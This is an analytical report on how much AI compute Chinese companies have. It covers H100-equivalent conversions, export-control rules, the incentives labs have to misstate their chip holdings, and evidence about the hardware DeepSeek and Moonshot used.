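# Incentives to misstate Chinese AI compute, and how to correct for them

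## What is being counted when someone says how much AI compute China has?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. How much of it Chinese companies have is central to the American argument over export controls, but nobody publishes an audited count. Most figures come from parties with a stake in the answer: Chinese AI labs and state bodies, the American chip designer Nvidia, US officials, advocates for and against export controls, rival AI companies, and analysts who sell their estimates. These figures differ by large factors. Some of the difference has nothing to do with honesty, because people often mean different things by "China's compute".

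### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia sells the best-known ones: the A100 of 2020, the H100 and H200 of its "Hopper" generation, and the newer "Blackwell" generation, which includes the B200. Huawei's Ascend series leads among Chinese designs. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the world's leading-edge supply. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.)

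Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by running large amounts of data through a cluster of chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer queries. The Washington think tank Institute for Progress explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that processing speed typically limits training, while inference is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

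### From chips to H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, take each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second and divide it by the H100's, which is about 1,979 trillion. They use "dense" speeds, which exclude the higher figures that manufacturers advertise for data full of zeros. For a mixed stock, the sum is:

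H100e = Σ (number of chips of a type × that type's peak 8-bit speed) ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed

The Supermicro case shows how much a count of chips can differ from a count in H100-equivalents (H100e). US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at about 80,000 chips, or about 141,000 H100e. The H100e figure is higher because Epoch AI assumes that half the chips were B200s, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s. Those 40,000 B200s make 100,000 H100e, and the other 40,000 chips add about one each.

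The conversion is reversed for chips China bought legally. The table gives rounded estimates from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The estimates draw largely on Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Number acquired | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 1.00 |
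| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |

The four Nvidia rows add up to about 1.9 million chips but only about 440,000 H100e, so someone can accurately quote the chip count to make Chinese purchases sound large or the H100e total to make them sound small.

H100e measures arithmetic speed and ignores memory, so it suits training better than inference. The H20 is the worst case. It counts as 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably the better chip for serving a model to users because of its unusually high memory bandwidth. The H200 scores the same as an H100 although it has more and faster memory. For the Ascend chips, the arithmetic speeds are also uncertain. Published 16-bit speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. No 8-bit figure exists for the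 910C, so You and colleagues assume that it is double the 16-bit one.

### Four channels

Chinese companies get compute in four ways.

Legal imports are mostly Nvidia chips, with a few from its American rival AMD. ChinaTalk is most confident in this part of its count because the sellers are listed companies that file accounts.

Domestic production means accelerators designed in China, even if some of their components are imported. Huawei is far ahead, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and several smaller firms. Until the US tightened the relevant export controls, Huawei imported high-bandwidth memory, as well as logic dies (the part of the chip that computes) from TSMC.

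Smuggling brings in chips that US rules forbid exporting to China without a licence. Typically, a buyer in a third country orders servers and sends them on. Diversion is the broader term for this practice, which becomes smuggling once the chips are inside China. The total smuggled through 2025 is very uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% interval running from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

Remote access is the use of chips in data centres abroad, often in Southeast Asia, by Chinese users. ChinaTalk calls its own figure for this channel "the mother of all uncertainties". Customs records don't capture this use.

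### The rules, in order

Which channel a chip belongs to depends on the date, because both governments have kept changing the rules.

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad US controls on AI chips. They restricted chips that exceeded set limits on both arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of their links to other chips, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept roughly the same arithmetic speed but had slower links, and Chinese customers bought them legally for about a year.

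BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The chip provisions took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 for China. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Confusion about that requirement lasted until BIS restated it on 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

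In April 2025 the Commerce Department put the H20 under a licence requirement as well. Washington relented in July, but Chinese regulators then restricted imports of the chip. The Institute for Progress reports that by December 2025 they had banned both the H20 and another cut-down Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to push buyers towards Chinese designs.

The largest loosening on the American side also came in December 2025, when news broke that the Commerce Department would allow H200 exports. BIS made the change formal on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class and weaker chips with case-by-case review, subject to a volume cap, testing in the US and customer checks.

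In July 2026 the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). By August Beijing was granting import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first deliveries. James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

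Remote access remained generally legal until 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a "significant" volume of compute to a company headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes American-owned operations that meet reporting conditions.

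The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a very small cluster for a leading lab.

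Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said on 17 November that the company would stop selling the H200 chip in China, according to Technopolis News in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). As of December 2026, such sales still appear to be legally open to licensing, because the summary of the November rule mentions no change to January's case-by-case policy.

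The term "restricted chip" is therefore ambiguous. A Chinese company that bought H800s in September 2023 bought them lawfully, but two months later the same model was forbidden. If an American official says that the company has restricted chips and the company replies that it obeyed the law, they can both be right.

### Four ways a figure can mislead

The simplest way to misstate compute is to give a number or destination that the speaker knows is wrong. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that the intermediary could not have stored or used as many servers as it ordered. If they are right, any paperwork that named it as the final user was false, and any tally of Chinese imports based on that paperwork was wrong. Most of the allegations in that case remain unproven.

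Silence is more common, and has fewer drawbacks for the silent party. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would give any indication. A reader who adds up the public figures risks counting this undisclosed compute as zero. The Federal Reserve (2026) avoids this error in a note that charts large AI clusters by country. It labels the Chinese data, which cover only verified systems, as lower bounds.

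Some figures also rest on a convenient definition, so they are accurate for something other than what the listener has in mind. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a slide showing six million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China. According to the small print, each chip counted as two because its package holds two pieces of silicon, so the usual count would be three million. The US Commerce Department's figure for Huawei's 2025 output may be another example. It was just 200,000 Ascends, while You and colleagues consider about 800,000 most likely. They suggest that the official number may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, it could be correct without showing how many Ascends Chinese companies received.

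Estimates can be wrong even when no one has a motive to misstate them. In January 2026 Epoch AI's staff found a bug in their model of Nvidia's sales. The code used higher prices than they had intended, and because the model divides revenue by price, it undercounted the chips. In the same update they raised their estimate of the computing capacity of Google's chips by 36%, after experts commented on their assumptions. Estimates can also be wrong because evidence has not yet come out. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of compute smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro news broke.

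These four can look identical from outside. A figure that seems too low by a factor of four may be a lie, or an unread footnote may explain it. It is easier to look for the footnote first.

### How two truthful speakers can disagree

A hypothetical Chinese company owns 10,000 H20s in Beijing (1,500 H100e) and rents 5,000 B200s in Malaysia (12,500 H100e). Someone counting only the chips it owns in China would say it has 1,500 H100e, while someone counting all the chips it can use would say 14,000. Both figures are correct, though they differ by a factor of about nine.

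Real national figures show a milder version of this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page uses customs and production data to report that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the world's stock, but about 1.0 million of that is remote access, and without it the share falls to 9%. The two sources use different methods and dates, so the close match is partly luck, but most of the apparent disagreement comes from whether compute located outside China is counted.

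Counting the chips located in China also gives a different total from counting the chips Chinese companies own. ByteDance and Tencent may buy H200s but must keep them abroad, so those chips would count only toward the second total. Neither total shows how much compute Chinese labs use, because a lab can truthfully report owning very few chips while it trains a large model on rented ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership, and warns that most leading AI developers, in any country, do not own the chips they use.

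The last choice is between peak and usable capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as a source of compute in China by rated speed, but adds that the ratings may not reflect real performance. The Institute for Progress describes the software on Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters. Smuggled Nvidia chips also have less usable capacity because Nvidia will not service them, though ChinaTalk considers it an open question how much that matters. There is no agreed way to convert peak capacity to usable capacity for either kind of chip.

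A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision at which it is rated. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while Hoppers and Ascends cannot. The Institute for Progress estimated that, assuming no exports or smuggling, the US would gain 21 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026 when measured at 8-bit speeds, and 49 times as much if Blackwells are rated at 4-bit.

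## Why would a Chinese company understate its restricted chips?

A Chinese AI lab that publishes an honest list of its Nvidia chips takes several risks to gain some credit with engineers and perhaps some confidence from investors. The largest risks come from Washington, but Beijing would also dislike parts of the list. A lab can avoid most of these risks by not disclosing its chips, and it may also have a commercial reason to publish a low number.

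### The Entity List

The main American penalty is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation anything subject to US export rules. The government added Zhipu, one of China's leading AI labs, in January 2025, and officials refuse licences to supply it by default. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who is listed. It needs "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a name by majority vote and without prior notice, but must be unanimous to remove one.

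Buying American hardware can be grounds for a listing. The government added Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, for "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" in support of military modernisation, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). In another round, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave similar grounds for listing 27 Chinese entities. Zhipu's listing rested on military uses of its AI research, so it is weaker evidence that chips lead to a listing. None of the stated grounds in these cases included anything a company had published about its hardware. But a lab that published its chip count would give the committee some of the "specific and articulable facts" it needs for a listing.

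Companies can also be penalized for lying to officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) listed six companies, two of them in China, for evasive conduct that included giving false or incomplete information during end-use checks, which are inspections of how a buyer is using an exported item. By staying silent in public, a company avoids both the risk of being listed for lying to an inspector and the evidence that a truthful public statement would provide.

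How much a listing hurts a company is unclear. Zhipu said that it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. But Zhipu had an incentive to reassure its customers. A listing should hurt companies such as ByteDance and Tencent more, because they had legal H200 purchases to lose, though Nvidia's withdrawal of the H200 from China has reduced that loss.

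### Suppliers and middlemen

US export law often depends on what the exporter knew. The Institute for Progress (IFP) explained in April 2025 that "knowledge" includes "awareness of a high probability", and that officials can infer it from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An exporter who sees a red flag has a duty to inquire. If a Chinese lab announces that it trains on 5,000 B200s in Malaysia, the supplier of those chips can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. The remote-access rule of November 2026 adds to the lab's risk because it also depends on what the exporter knows, which the lab's own announcement could establish.

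Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how quickly a supplier can lose access. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The US government added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the government did not say a diversion had occurred. Any Chinese customer relying on Megaspeed to expand would have been affected long before the government acted, and without proof of wrongdoing.

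The same order covered six other companies. ChinaTechNews describes one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba. If so, the government has already penalised part of one of China's largest cloud providers over a risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security had set a precedent in January 2025 when it listed the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, partly because the company might divert chips to Huawei (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025).

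Prosecutors can also pursue the people who move the chips. Besides the Supermicro indictment, Epoch AI lists a case against a business called Hao Global, in which a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. All the diversion cases Epoch AI knows of involved middlemen. If a lab published how many H100s it had and when it got them, investigators could compare those figures with the middlemen's shipments.

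### What happened when Tencent mentioned its chips

Disclosing even a legal purchase can be risky. Tencent's engineers mentioned on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that they had trained a model called Hunyuan-Large on Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia was allowed to sell H20s to China at the time, but a separate US rule forbade supplying them for a "supercomputer" there, defined as a system that performs at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet.

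IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed. With fewer, Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large, but DeepSeek said it had trained a similarly sized model in under two months. IFP concluded that Tencent had very likely broken the rule, and that the cluster DeepSeek described probably broke it too. It urged the government to block $16 billion of H20 orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

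This was a loose inference. The instructions with Tencent's note covered only fine-tuning (adjusting a model after its main training), and IFP was arguing for tighter controls. The US government restricted the H20 shortly afterwards. There is no evidence that the GitHub note influenced the decision, but a company lawyer who read IFP's analysis would have good reason to remove chip names from the next release.

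### A share listing in Hong Kong

Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, has business deals to protect as well as its chip supply. It has filed confidentially to sell shares in Hong Kong and is discussing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi and share the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). TNW's *Export controls went after China's chips* cites a Bloomberg report that the share sale could raise up to $5 billion and that the banks include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank. If Moonshot admitted that it held smuggled chips, those banks' lawyers and the three cloud companies would have a reason to hesitate.

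Disclosing restricted chips might not stop a share sale. TNW notes that US export controls do not govern what American banks may underwrite. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and investors asked for more shares than it offered. A company in Moonshot's position probably has more reason to fear a delay or a lower price than a failed sale.

### The second audience, in Beijing

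Chinese law gives companies little reason to hide chips just because the US forbids them. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and the sellers are not very discreet. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips.

Beijing decides which Nvidia chips may enter China. Its policy blocks Blackwells, which the US also bars from sale to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. A company that owns Blackwells in a Chinese data centre may therefore have reason to hide them from both governments.

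Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic accelerators. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that by the time President Trump agreed to allow H200 sales, Beijing had switched to promoting Huawei and other local designers. The research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, and Huawei's to reach about 50%. A lab that credits Nvidia for its best model embarrasses the government. Yet labs may have little choice but to use foreign chips. Tom's Hardware, quoting another outlet, reports that a researcher at a large Chinese technology company considered it difficult or impossible to train frontier models on domestic ones.

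Outsiders don't know how severely Beijing would punish a company for admitting that it has restricted chips. Tom's Hardware calls it an open secret that many leading Chinese companies own or can use Blackwells, and reports no crackdown so far. Some observers suspect that officials are deliberately ignoring this so that Chinese labs can catch up. If so, a lab still has a reason to be discreet, because a public announcement would be harder for officials to ignore.

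This pressure affects which chips a company talks about, as well as how many. Zhipu's listed company, Knowledge Atlas, told shareholders in its annual results that it would invest more in "Day 0" adaptation of domestic chips, which means making new models run on them from the day of release. Such a statement pleases Beijing and can be true, but it doesn't show which chips trained the models.

### A small cluster looks efficient

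A company that only feared enforcement could publish nothing, so commercial advantage is a better explanation for a low published figure. If two labs have equally good models and one reports a tenth as many chips, customers and investors will assume that lab has better engineers and lower costs, and that reputation is worth money. TNW reports that Moonshot charges far less than its American rivals and that the release of its Kimi K3 model contributed to a worldwide fall in technology shares.

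A lab can report a flattering figure without lying by counting only the chips behind the final training run and leaving out failed runs, smaller experiments and the chips that serve customers. DeepSeek, for instance, said it used a cluster of 2,048 H800s for one model, and a reader could easily mistake that for all the chips the company had. Labs in any country have a motive to report flattering figures, even when their chips are legal, so a suspiciously small cluster is only weak evidence of smuggling.

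### Reasons to disclose

Investors give a lab a reason to overstate its capacity, because they want to know that it can serve the customers it hopes to win. Moonshot once had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of GPUs, according to TNW, and a company in that position might be tempted to exaggerate. But admitting a shortage can also help a company raise money, because it suggests strong demand. Knowledge Atlas told its shareholders that demand for compute had outstripped supply since February 2026.

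Hong Kong law discourages outright lies in a prospectus by making directors civilly and criminally liable for untrue statements. TNW notes that a Chinese AI company has to disclose its exposure to US restrictions in its prospectus. An explicit chip count there would therefore deserve more trust than the same number in an interview. But a company can truthfully write that it rents computing power from third parties without naming any chip.

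Engineers have their own reasons to disclose what hardware they use. Other researchers give more credit to work they can reproduce, and reproducing it often requires details of the hardware. Labs that release their models for anyone to run also have to tell users what equipment they need. Moonshot recommends at least 64 H20s for running Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware, but that doesn't establish what Moonshot used to train it.

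### What silence shows

American labs keep quiet too, like the cloud providers that ChinaTalk asked. OpenAI withheld the hardware and the amount of training compute from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. A rival could use such figures to estimate a lab's costs or guess the size of its next model, so secrecy makes commercial sense even for a company with nothing illegal to hide.

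Many Chinese companies also bought their chips legally. IFP, despite favouring tighter controls, wrote that the vast majority of the chips behind DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models were H800s and H20s that Nvidia had been free to sell. A company with legal chips may still prefer not to disclose them, because the rules keep changing and because Tencent's openness led to an accusation. The company may also have promised a supplier confidentiality.

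A lab's silence about its hardware is weak evidence that it has smuggled chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of labs with smuggled chips would stay silent, and so would 75% of labs without them. Silence would then be only 1.27 times as likely from a lab with smuggled chips as from one without, which should raise a reader's confidence that the lab has them from, say, 50% to about 56%. A lab that named its chips for years and stopped just after a ban would be more suspicious, though it might have stopped because it got better legal advice.

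A company may also want different audiences to believe different things about its chips:

| Audience | Figure the company would prefer | Cost of being caught understating |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | No restricted chips | Entity Listing, prosecution of its middlemen; lying to inspectors is itself a ground for listing |
| Chip sellers and data-centre hosts | Too few to raise a red flag | Loss of the supplier |
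| Chinese regulators | Few Nvidia chips, many domestic ones | Possibly lost import permission; no known crackdown |
| Share buyers and their banks | Ample capacity, all of it legal | Liability for a false prospectus, a delayed or cheaper share sale |
| Customers and the press | A small training cluster, with plenty of chips to serve users | Loss of its reputation for efficiency |
| Other researchers | An accurate figure for one training run | Loss of scientific credibility |

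## How do DeepSeek's and Moonshot's public statements compare with other evidence?

US officials have accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has published detailed figures for some of its training runs, but most of what outsiders know about Moonshot's chips comes from officials, journalists' sources and loan documents.

### What DeepSeek published about V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and named the hardware in a technical report. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a researcher's analysis, quotes the main passage. Training on each trillion tokens (words or parts of words) took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days "on our own cluster with 2048 H800 GPUs". The main run used 2.664 million GPU-hours and finished in under two months, and later stages brought the total to just under 2.8 million. DeepSeek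 multiplied that total by a hypothetical rent of $2 per GPU-hour to get about $5.6 million, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*.

These figures hold together. V3 uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

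Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, V3's training computation comes to about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 17% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed. That is unremarkable, since no lab keeps its chips at peak speed for a whole run. So 2,048 H800s could have trained V3 in the time DeepSeek gave, without any hidden chips. The calculation can't prove that DeepSeek used only those chips.

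The cost figure misled more people than the chip count did. DeepSeek warned that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and test runs on "architectures, algorithms or data". The figure is a notional rent for the chips, so it also excludes what DeepSeek paid to buy them. If an H800 cost about as much as an H100 did at release, roughly $34,000, then 2,048 of them would have cost about $70 million, more than twelve times the published figure. That estimate doesn't include buildings, networking or staff.

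Interconnects stresses that a lab's compute figures depend heavily on the story it wants to tell. Its author would probably also have emphasized a small number in DeepSeek's position, because that motivates a team better than "my cluster is bigger than yours". DeepSeek never said that 2,048 was its total chip count, so the research firm SemiAnalysis's claim of 50,000 Hoppers doesn't contradict it.

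### The A100s that DeepSeek mentioned later

In September 2025 the journal Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1, its reasoning model. Reuters reported that the paper put the training cost at $294,000 and the hardware at 512 H800s, neither of which had appeared in the version DeepSeek released that January. Reuters set the cost beside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training "foundational" models had cost much more than $100 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further and the $294,000 excludes what it had already spent on V3.

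In the supplement to the paper, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, and said it had used them to prepare experiments on a smaller model. This confirmed that the 2,048 H800s were not its whole stock. Owning A100s is not incriminating, since Chinese companies could buy them legally until October 2022. Reuters had already reported that DeepSeek was one of the few Chinese companies with an A100 supercomputing cluster.

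In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, but neither Nvidia nor the officials said how many chips were involved.

A letter sent in January 2026 gives some support to DeepSeek's account that it used H800s. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to complain that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), he cited Nvidia records about "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" that let R1 make better use of its H800s. Because he was criticizing Nvidia, Moolenaar had no reason to make DeepSeek's account look better, and his evidence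 makes it very hard to argue that DeepSeek only pretended to use H800s. It doesn't rule out that DeepSeek also used H100s, because Nvidia's engineers would not necessarily have known about chips DeepSeek bought from somebody else.

### The Blackwell allegation

In December 2025, an unverified news report alleged that DeepSeek was training its next model on smuggled Blackwells. Smugglers had supposedly installed the chips in "phantom" data centres in unnamed countries, then dismantled them and carried them into mainland China. Nvidia called the story unsubstantiated and "far-fetched" but promised to look into any credible tip (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek*). Nvidia disputed the evidence for the story but offered none about where the chips are, which it may not know.

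Two months later an unnamed senior Trump administration official made the accusation on the government's behalf. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were "likely" at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek did not respond.

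The only public evidence for the allegation is therefore the official's word. It carries some weight, because governments can intercept messages and question middlemen in ways that journalists can't. The claim is also fairly specific, since the official named a chip generation and a region. But officials have their own policy aims, and this one spoke while the administration was still deciding whether DeepSeek could buy H200s.

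The official added that DeepSeek would probably remove the technical indicators of American chips from its model before release. This may well have been true, but it also meant that nothing DeepSeek published could disprove the allegation, because a lack of Blackwell traces could be explained by DeepSeek having removed them.

An analyst can't count the official's remarks and the December story as two independent pieces of evidence without knowing where the information in each came from. The official may have relied on the same informants as the story, or on the story itself. Reuters nevertheless described the remarks as confirmation by the US government. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, drew a policy lesson from them, telling Reuters that "reliance on smuggled Blackwells" showed how short Chinese companies were of domestic chips.

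### What the V4 report says about Huawei

DeepSeek released V4 on 23 April 2026. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that it had "validated the fine-grained EP scheme on both NVIDIA GPUs and HUAWEI Ascend NPUs". Some press reports turned this into a claim that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's chips.

The sentence refers only to DeepSeek's scheme for expert parallelism (EP). V4 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many sub-networks of which only a few handle any given token. Expert parallelism spreads those sub-networks over many chips, which then lose time waiting for data from each other. DeepSeek's scheme splits the experts into small groups, so that a chip can compute for one group while the data for the next is still travelling. The company measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times for jobs such as "rollouts",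 in which a model generates answers during reinforcement learning. This shows that DeepSeek had access to some Ascends and got one piece of software working well on them, which it could have done with a small number of chips.

The training section of *DeepSeek-V4* gives the number of tokens, the batch sizes and the learning rates, but not the type of chip, the number of chips or the cost. Other details hint at Nvidia chips. DeepSeek wrote that it had matched its code to Nvidia's compiler so that results would agree bit for bit, and the released version of its EP software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concludes that DeepSeek still trained the model on Nvidia chips, though it states this as fact in one place and says "probably" in another.

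Chinese reporting helps to explain where the Huawei story came from. ChinaTalk quotes the Beijing news outlet 36Kr, whose sources blamed V4's delay partly on moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend, and described a serious training failure in mid-2025. So DeepSeek seems to have tried to train on Huawei's chips. A popular Chinese technology blogger called V4 "from top to bottom, a model designed for domestic chips", but also said that its training still used Nvidia's ecosystem, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

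DeepSeek's announcement was about serving V4 to customers. The company said a shortage of high-end compute limited its capacity, and it expected prices to fall once Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume. Huawei confirmed the next day that its machines could run V4.

Neither this evidence nor the size of the model settles whether DeepSeek used Blackwells. V4-Pro, the larger version, uses 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, almost three times as many as V3. The 2,048 H800s used for V3 would have needed about 160 days at the speed they reached then. That is slow but feasible, since 16 months passed between the two releases. The real workload was larger, because the estimate leaves out failed runs, experiments and the training that follows the main run, so DeepSeek probably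 used more than 2,048 chips, but they did not need to be Blackwells.

One detail does fit the allegation. DeepSeek wrote that in the part of V4's attention mechanism that picks out the earlier text relevant to the next token, the numbers are "multiplied entirely in FP4", a 4-bit format. Blackwells and the Ascend 950 can do that, but Hoppers can't. DeepSeek may have had some Blackwells to test on, but it might equally have rented a few abroad, received early Ascend 950s, or written the code for hardware that its users would have. DeepSeek also introduced this 4-bit training only in post-training, after the main run. Even then, it converted the experts' 4-bit weights back to 8-bit for the training calculations so that it could keep its existing 8-bit software, which would have worked on Hoppers.

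DeepSeek's silence about the chips it used to train V4 is also more informative than most labs' silence, because it named its training chips for V3 and R1. Training on Blackwells would explain the change, but so would a wish to please Beijing, which wanted DeepSeek to prove the worth of Chinese chips. The ban on H800s can't explain it, because the ban was already a year old when DeepSeek named those chips in the V3 report. Before releasing V4, DeepSeek also withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, and Reuters could not immediately find out why.

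### The leaked investor meeting

DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in May 2026. In July, people began circulating a purported transcript of an online meeting that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held with investors on 20 May. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek has about 20,000 "H-series" equivalents, most of which arrived in the previous two months, and about 16,000 Huawei Ascend cards. He also says that most of the machines still to come are Nvidia's.

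DeepSeek has not authenticated any of this. The Low Down, a newsletter by the research firm Momentum Works, translated parts of the discussion and warned that the speaker had not confirmed it. Its editors considered some of the material sensitive, and the questions they published contain no chip counts. The published parts sound like a founder talking at length about research, but that is weak evidence about the numbers, because someone could have altered a few figures in an otherwise genuine transcript.

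If the transcript is genuine, Liang was trying to raise money from his listeners, so he had a reason to exaggerate. He also had reasons not to exaggerate too much. The Low Down reports that he put up 40% of the 50 billion yuan himself, and the other investors could later ask to see the machines. The remark about Nvidia would annoy officials in both Washington and Beijing, which makes it more believable, but only if Liang actually said it.

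The figures are also hard to convert to H100 equivalents (H100e). "H-series" could cover anything from an H20 to an H200, so DeepSeek had 20,000 H100e if Liang meant chips as fast as an H100, but 3,000 if he was counting H20s. The total also depends on whether the 20,000 includes the Ascends. If they were 910Cs, the 16,000 Ascends would come to about 12,300 H100e and make up most of the total and most of the recent deliveries.

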